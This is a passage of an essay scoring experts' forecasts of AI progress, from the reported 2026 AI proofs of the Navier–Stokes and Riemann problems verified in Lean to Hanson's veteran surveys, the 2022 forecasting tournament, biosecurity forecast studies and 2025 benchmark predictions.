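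Tao changed his mind more gradually. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), in September 2024 he compared one of the company's models to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026 he was using its successors regularly in research. The following month he still described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Gasarch, a complexity theorist, forecast three times when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient program can approximate the answer even slightly better than today's methods do. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalled that in 2006 he had expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he had expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he was thinking of another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, among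 results on 372 problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Gasarch's first date was too early and his second was right, but his third was too late because he extended it just as the method changed.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down after a finite time. On 11 June 2026, Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, wrote that new results challenged AI's promise on this question and suggested "a more human path forward". On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal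 system had proved that singularities can form. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at the company had directed 10,000 autonomous agents, copies of a model that plan and carry out steps by themselves.

The head of Google DeepMind was therefore too optimistic about the date by only about two months, though the solution came from a rival. The president of the Clay Institute was proved wrong within fifteen months.

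### What Lean checks

Nobody could have read all this mathematics quickly enough to trust it. OpenAI and the authors of the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces it to Leonardo de Moura, who started it at Microsoft in 2013 in order to prove that software works correctly. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

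`theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact already in Lean's own library or in Mathlib, a large collection of definitions and theorems that volunteers maintain. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the theorem only if each one follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of logical rules. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

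A proof assistant's kernel does not check whether a theorem's statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because there are no negative ones. Someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they had in mind. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and its definitions themselves, but for a long proof that may mean reading one page instead of thousands. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 several AI results without a Lean proof had been withdrawn, but none with one.

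### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If every whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, the expected number of primes up to a million would be about 78,627. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130, well under 1,000, the square root of a million. The hypothesis says, roughly, that as one counts higher, the error never grows much faster than the square root. Thousands of published results assume it.

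Mathematicians had long known how to prove a statement similar to the Riemann hypothesis, first proved by André Weil, for curves over finite fields. These curves are equations in number systems with finitely many numbers, such as the remainders after division by 7. Litt told Epoch AI that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself should look like Weil's, but that several of Weil's steps make no sense for ordinary whole numbers.

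S. A. Stepanov later found another proof for curves. He counted the points on a curve by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each point counts as ten zeros, there are at most 100 points. The number of repetitions is called the multiplicity, and nobody knew what its equivalent should be for the whole numbers.

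On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a situation where the same trick might apply to primes. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function on one space into a related function on another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

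The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day after the announcement. Alpöge used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had examined, and two separate tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. Several independent kernels accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a number theorist's own check found no errors in any of the files.

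So far people trust the proof much more than they understand it. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

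Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks it slightly unfair to treat 2035 as a current prediction, because many people on the site do not update their old forecasts, but he doubts that their real estimate was anywhere near 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent.

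A strong hint had come a month earlier, when AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis that already implied most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. The evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was "still several more years" away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things.

### How wrong was the LEAP panel?

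The panel's 10 per cent, like Fermi's "remote possibility", was not a mistake merely because the event happened. If "by 2027" meant the end of that year and the panel's chance was spread evenly over time, the median expert gave about a 4 per cent chance of a Millennium solution within twelve months. The solution was therefore a surprise, but one surprise does little to show that the forecast was wrong.

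The second solution came ten weeks after the first, which makes the panel's forecast harder to excuse. If problems were solved independently at the rate the median forecast implied, the chance of two solutions within fifteen months would be less than one in 500. The problems are not independent, because a system that can solve one is more likely to be able to solve another. But in that case the panel's low figures must have reflected doubt about the general ability of AI, which the experts underestimated. They probably gave too much weight to the record of the past 25 years, when no such system existed.

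Blaming mathematicians for this would be unfair, because the LEAP experts were computer scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. Litt knew how hard the problems were but had to guess how fast AI would improve, while the computer scientists on the panel were in roughly the opposite position. Both expected a long wait, as did the superforecasters and the public, who had no special knowledge of either subject.

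### Could language models do it?

Some panellists predicted the method as well as the date. Those with low forecasts often argued that large language models could not solve Millennium problems. Several said the field needed "entirely new architectures", and some named neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with programs that follow logical rules. Others wrote that pattern matching does not extend to deep creativity. One domain expert said AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that leading mathematicians would find very easy.

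This was a mistake about which route would work. Alpöge used Claude, a large language model. The panellists with high forecasts had mostly expected steady improvements to existing models to be enough, especially with Lean and human collaborators, and the Riemann proof came about in roughly that way.

Lean gives the neurosymbolic view some support, since it is the kind of rule-following program that view calls for, and people accept the Riemann proof only because Lean checked it. But Lean had existed since 2013, and it did not supply the proof's chain of theta lifts. Most of these doubters had asked for a new kind of model, but the change that mattered was improvement in the existing kind.

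In 2024, Borcherds had put little weight on mathematicians' claims that AI would never manage certain things because it lacked real understanding. Twenty or thirty years earlier, strong chess players had told him that computers would soon stop improving because they would never understand some things about chess, and "this never happened". After Navier–Stokes, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that a mathematician had compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

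Borcherds was right about the wall, but his ten-year estimate for AI to overtake humans at research now looks much too long, at least for solving problems that have already been stated. Overtaking humans at research could mean more than that. A week before the Navier–Stokes result, in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), Litt said models still lacked intuition, theory building and the ability to choose good questions. It is harder to check whether AI has caught up on these than to check a proof.

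Tao was wrong to doubt that AI would do unassisted research before late 2027. Mowshowitz reported in October that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems for that month's release, mostly with a single prompt each. Tao's 2023 forecast was much more accurate. He named the right year, and he expected AI to become reliable when people connected it to programs that check proofs, which turned out to be the main reason mathematicians could trust its results. His word "co-author" was too modest for Claude's part in the Riemann proof, since its human partner says he cannot yet follow all of it.

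### Was it an outside breakthrough?

The Riemann proof looks at first like the work of insiders. A number theorist chose the approach and guided the early stages, and the proof uses Stepanov's idea, theta lifts and many other tools from number theory. Litt's view that a proof should imitate the proofs for curves was nearly right, although the model was Stepanov's proof rather than Weil's. Claude used number theorists' theories throughout, whereas IBM did not use linguists' theories when it translated French by counting words.

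The Navier–Stokes case is similarly mixed. Human experts were already close to the problem when OpenAI made its announcement. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress that he and Alpöge had made on related equations, based on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

But the large language model that made the difference came from machine learning, so it was an outside method even though Alpöge, who used it, was an insider. The proof it produced is probably best described as an inside one. The forecasts support this view, since the mathematicians' opinions about the shape of a proof held up fairly well, but they misjudged how soon a tool from another field would be able to find one.

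It is harder to fairly call a wrong forecast a specialist's error when no profession specialized in predicting when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Litt, who had tested the models on his own problems for years, was as close to a specialist as anyone, and he revised his opinion before most others did.

### Fortnow, Aaronson and P versus NP

The largest forecast still open concerns the P versus NP problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems. It asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a computer has to look at only 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible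 one, and there are far too many to try. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

Fortnow wrote that post on 3 December 2026. He believes that P ≠ NP and that he will not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient program anybody could write, including every setting of the weights in a neural network, and he sees no good approach. He compares pointing language models at the problem to getting cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon. Theorists have also proved that certain families of techniques, including some obvious ones, cannot settle the question.

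His own record should make readers cautious. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a month before his December post, he admitted he had not imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He said he had given up predicting what it would prove next, except for P versus NP, which he thought needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own.

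A commenter on the December post objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people would not solve the problem in hundreds of years either. The commenter also cited the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it meant ruling out every possible arrangement, which must once have looked just as hopeless.

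Aaronson drew the opposite conclusion from that autumn's results. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the result using two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Like a proof of P ≠ NP, they rule out every method of a certain kind, but they cover a more restricted kind.

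The next day OpenAI settled how fast anyone can multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. The best possible method takes about *n* to the power 9/4, which for *n* = 1,000 is around 5.6 million steps instead of a billion. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident, wrongly, that the exponent was 2. He was more shocked that AI could prove that the exponent is above 2 at all, because he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

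Neither man gave a date or a probability. Aaronson could later say that "not far" meant a longer time, and nobody can confirm Fortnow's prediction in Fortnow's lifetime. Bettors were more exact. Within a week, the price on a prediction market for a solution before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thought 5 per cent had been too low and the jump was an overreaction.

| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
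|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Tao | AI of 2026, used properly and with other tools, will be a trustworthy co-author | Right on date and on the need for proof checkers |
| Late 2024 | Borcherds | About ten years until AI overtakes people at research | Probably much too late; not precise enough to score |
| Late 2024 | Terence Tao | Unassisted research very unlikely within three to four years | Timing error: it took less than two |
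| Late 2024 | Terence Tao | Hard FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | Timing error: 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier by September 2026 |
| January 2025 | Head of Google DeepMind | A Millennium problem within a year and a half | About two months too early; a rival solved it |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt | At most about a 25 per cent chance of *Annals*-level papers by AI by March 2030 | Open; in February 2026 he expected to lose |
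| June 2025 | President of the Clay Institute | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems | Timing error: solution fifteen months later |
| July 2025 | Daniel Litt | An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not clearly on the horizon | No date; proof sixteen months later |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP, median expert | AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem: 10 per cent by 2027, 20 by 2030, 60 by 2040 | Two solutions by November 2026 |
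| August–September 2025 | Some LEAP panellists | Language models cannot do it; new architectures needed | Route error |
| Around the end of 2025 | Daniel Litt | AI alone solves no Millennium problem in ten years; 15 per cent chance of a Riemann proof | Timing error: both happened within a year |
| January 2026, recalled in October | Gasarch | Unique Games proof in 10 to 20 years | Timing error: it came the same year |
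| November 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Riemann hypothesis settled in 2035 | Timing error of nine years |
| November 2026 | Aaronson | A proof of P ≠ NP is not far | Open |
| December 2026 | Lance Fortnow | No proof in his lifetime | Open |

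## How accurate were specialists' AI forecasts when they were scored?

Famous surprises such as Go and the Riemann hypothesis can't show how often specialists are wrong. For a fairer test, researchers have to fix a list of questions in advance, collect numerical answers from many people, and later score every answer, including the unsurprising ones.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose political experts misremembered their own forecasts, scored more than 80,000 forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They were made over about two decades by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On the whole, these people did about as well as someone who gives every possible outcome the same probability. Experts on a subject were hardly better at forecasting it than well-read experts on something else, and simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend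 will continue, beat both groups. People who explained everything by one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own speciality.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to 1950, for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

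### Hanson's veterans

Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked specialists about the past of their own subfields, which they knew much better than the future of AI as a whole. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI and, as he relates in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that in twenty years the subject had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

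Over the next five years he collected answers from fourteen more people, most of whom had worked in a subfield for decades. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had understood it twenty years earlier, because a field looks more successful if its members redefine it around the problems they have solved.

If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and continues at the same rate, then

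years left = T/f − T

If 20 years of research covers 5 per cent of the distance to human-level AI, the full distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years at that rate, so 380 years remain. If it covers 10 per cent, 180 years remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps a great many centuries.

| Specialist and subfield | Year asked | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate | Change of pace |
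|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not given |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
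| Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last five years |
| Jeff Legault, robotics | 2016 | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last five years |

The forecasts for language failed most clearly. Cardie's answer, one of the most optimistic, implied a wait until 2093, and Kautz's implied 2196. By 2026 large language models routinely translated, summarised documents and answered questions on almost any subject. They may not have reached human level in everything people do with language, but nobody could now defend a wait of 170 years. At the 2012 conference, a program that wrote sentences about short videos impressed Hanson most. Human judges found 26.7 per cent of its sentences true, which he thought was good for such a hard problem. Commercial models now describe videos routinely.

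Mitchell's estimate that AI was 5 per cent of the way to analogical reasoning now also looks too low. Claude drew an analogy that number theorists had failed to find when it proposed a chain of theta lifts as the whole-number equivalent of multiplicity on a curve. One striking analogy doesn't prove general ability, and there is no agreed scale for this skill. Still, a field with 95 per cent of the way to go should not have produced that analogy within fourteen years.

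Shanahan's case is odder because his estimate may well still be right. He judged that knowledge representation, the project of writing down facts and rules in a formal language that a computer can reason with, was no more than a tenth complete. But language models pick up a great deal of knowledge from ordinary text without anyone writing it down formally, so progress in formal representation no longer determines when a computer can use what people know.

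Pessimism was more accurate for robotic grasping. Robots pick and pack objects in some factories and warehouses, but in 2026 they still can't match a person's hands across the range of objects in an ordinary kitchen. Taken literally, Dollar's answer puts human-level grasping after the year 3990. That date looks absurd, and he had noticed that progress was accelerating, but he was right that most of the distance remained. A likely reason is that nobody had recorded how objects feel and move in the hand at anything near the scale of the text on the internet. Veterans of constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions, as in a timetable, were right that computers had already surpassed humans. Boi Faltings said they had already done so twenty years earlier, while Kautz said they had been at human level then and had since passed it.

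The specialists had described only past progress, and Hanson made the forecast by extending it in a straight line. That method misleads when whatever drives progress is growing exponentially. If $1 grows by 10 per cent a year, it takes about 217 years to reach $1 billion and only 24 more to reach $10 billion. Extending a straight line from the start through the $1 billion mark would put $10 billion about 1,950 years further away.

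If AI researchers had about a thousand times as much computing power in 2012 as in 1992, then 380 more years at the same rate, which is 19 such 20-year periods, would multiply it by 1000¹⁹, or 10⁵⁷. Hanson's calculation therefore implies that human-level AI needs more computing than is physically possible, although evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less. It makes more sense to conclude that "5 per cent of the way" was a poor measure of how much time remained.

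### How experience changed the answer

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked a larger sample similar questions. Machine learning researchers said how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's straight-line method to 107 of the answers and counts the remaining years from 2020.

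| Respondents | Number | Median implied wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| Subfield given as machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Narrow subfield, such as robotics | 70 | 44 |
| Hanson's survey, for comparison | About 15 | 372 |

Researchers who had worked longer in a subfield thought human-level performance was further away. Those who named a narrow subfield also implied a longer wait than those who named the whole field. This is strange, since a machine that matched people at all of machine learning would have to match them at each part. The figure of 142 years comes from only eight people, so one or two different answers could have changed it a lot. The gap between broad and narrow subfields is also doubtful, because AI Impacts counts 69 broad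 answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, but says it used only 107.

Veterans and newcomers may have given different estimates without disagreeing about their field's progress. Suppose that a subfield covered 5 per cent of the original distance from 1996 to 2011 and another 10 per cent from 2011 to 2016. A veteran of twenty years would report 15 per cent, which implies 20 ÷ 0.15 − 20, or about 113 more years. A colleague who arrived in 2011 would report 10 of the 95 points that remained when she started, or 10.5 per cent in five years, which implies about 43 more. Both describe the same history correctly, but the newcomer's estimate is shorter because she has worked only in the faster period. AI Impacts offers this explanation, and also suggests that people new to a field may overrate recent progress.

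The newcomers' shorter experience probably helped them here. Of all respondents, 67 per cent said progress in their subfield was speeding up, and if they were right, the average rate over a long career was too slow to use for forecasting. Speech recognition was one of the subfields respondents named, and that same year a machine matched professional transcribers on a benchmark. The forecasts for human-level AI in general, 2044 from the newcomers and 2162 from the longest-serving respondents, cannot be scored yet.

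### The 2022 tournament

Enough time has passed to score short-range forecasts from 2022. From June to October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers mainly wanted estimates of how likely AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change was to destroy civilisation, but they also asked many questions about the next few years so that they could check the participants' judgement sooner.

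Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and 89 were experts. The organisers call someone a domain expert on a question if they recruited that person for knowledge of its subject. Participants worked in teams through four stages and could earn money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

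By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those concerned the performance of AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems earned in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

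| Outcome | Domain experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the Olympiad, the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

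The Olympiad result was partly luck. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI points out that five of that year's six problems were easy or middling by the contest's standards, which had happened only once before since 2000. The AI systems solved those five, just enough for gold, and failed the sixth. In a normal year, with two hard problems, they might have missed gold. But luck can explain a forecasting error of only about a year, and the median forecasts had put gold in 2030 or later.

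### Were the experts better, or only more optimistic?

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own subject were almost equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The experts had an advantage on AI but not on climate technology, where participants expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

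In both subjects, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate on climate technology, which did not. Two subjects are too few to tell whether the AI experts understood something the superforecasters had missed or whether people are generally optimistic about their own field. The mathematicians and most of Hanson's veterans were not optimistic about AI in their fields, so the second explanation can't be the full one.

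The AI experts in the tournament were also an unusual selection. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the institute's finding that about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement expect AI to advance fast. Another commenter notes that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Some questions also received few expert answers. Only five to nine domain experts forecast when general AI would arrive, according to Rose Hadshar, who helped to write up the results.

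In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores for the next four summers. After one year, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 50.3 per cent, while the forecasters had predicted 12.7. Steinhardt and the AI experts he talked to had underestimated progress even more. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023, which were good. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranks himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus and ahead of the tournament's AI experts, who were ahead of its superforecasters.

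Steinhardt offers two reasons why the experts looked so much better the second time. Experts who bother to register a forecast may be better than average, and people take more care over a forecast with money at stake than over a casual remark. The second point is a reason for caution about some of the best-known AI predictions. Rémi Coulom's estimate that Go would take ten years, for example, was a remark to a journalist. If he had been asked for a probability for each year and promised a reward for accuracy, he might have looked harder at neural networks.

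In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed 55, because many had missed a model called Minerva, which raised the record from 7 to 50 in the middle of 2022. Experts may have done better simply because they knew about Minerva. Very recent papers mattered in AI in 2022, and a literature review in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that a superforecaster's skill in one subject does not necessarily transfer to another.

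### Simple rules and long-range beliefs

The typical participant in the tournament, expert or superforecaster, failed to beat two simple algorithms. One always predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend.

The list favored the no-change rule because it contained many unlikely events that did not happen and many quantities that change slowly, so the result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to. The rule would have been useless for AI benchmarks, where extending the trend has been more accurate, as it was with FrontierMath.

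Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of any of the long-term risks. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent, and the two groups differed most about AI. Four months of paid debate changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially about distant events for which they ran little risk of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

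### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Some AI forecasts also require knowledge of another subject. Biologists may know exactly how hard a biological problem is but not what the latest models can do. In two studies from the Forecasting Research Institute, biologists made opposite mistakes.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. According to the study's published summary, the median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. Researchers then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model, which had reached that level by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

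The specialists' timing was off by more than five years on an event that happened within months of the survey, and the generalists did no better. A model that could do the work was nearly finished when the specialists answered, so they needed up-to-date knowledge of AI more than foresight.

Later in 2025 the institute asked about practical help with laboratory work instead of test answers. Active Site, a nonprofit, was running a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks without a teacher. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would finish all three. Their forecasts appear in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift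 from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

| Median forecast or result | Internet only (%) | Internet and models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Nearly everyone expected the models to help, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. The groups were small, so the gaps between them are uncertain, but the same order appeared in more than three quarters of the repeated samples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data.

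The trial's figures are uncertain too. Only nine people finished all three tasks, four with models and five without. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also fitted a statistical model to the results of all the tasks together. For the core tasks, it estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' median forecasts imply a multiple of 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33, and the superforecasters' a multiple of 2. Comparing medians this way is crude, and both multiples lie within the range, but it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do with the internet alone. They expected nearly a third to succeed, and about one in fifteen did. Perhaps, after years of doing this work, the virologists had forgotten how hard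 it was to learn.

Specialists in biology thus underestimated a model's score on a test and overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the lab. Earlier forecasts showed the same pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 forecasts and found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power and the number of research papers. He doubted that all of these measures were closely related to AI progress. The number of new papers over six months, for instance, may depend mostly on conference deadlines.

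### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to score. Of the respondents, 73 per cent had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The group resembled the newcomers in the 2016 survey much more than Hanson's veterans.

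| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
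| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were almost exact. The forecasters were slightly less accurate than these results suggest, because OpenAI had announced o3, a new model that raised the FrontierMath record to 24 per cent, and the organisers added its scores a few weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had focused on the test's difficulty and had not extended the trend in its scores, and others thought companies would not want to advertise how well their models could break into computers.

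The survey's revenue forecasts were about half the true figure, an exception to the usual pattern in which practical effects lag behind benchmarks and forecasters overestimate them. The starting value respondents were shown was out of date, but correcting it explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI calculates that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which from the correct base of $6.4 billion gives at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

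Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers of its models. They gave a 30 per cent chance that it would move its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. They gave the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own a 60 and 65 per cent chance of rising, and both did. As in the 2022 tournament, long-range beliefs made little difference to short-range accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

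### LEAP's revisions in 2026

The median expert on the LEAP panel had given AI a 10 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. The panel answered a new set of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, after nine more months of progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares these answers with those from the summer of 2025.

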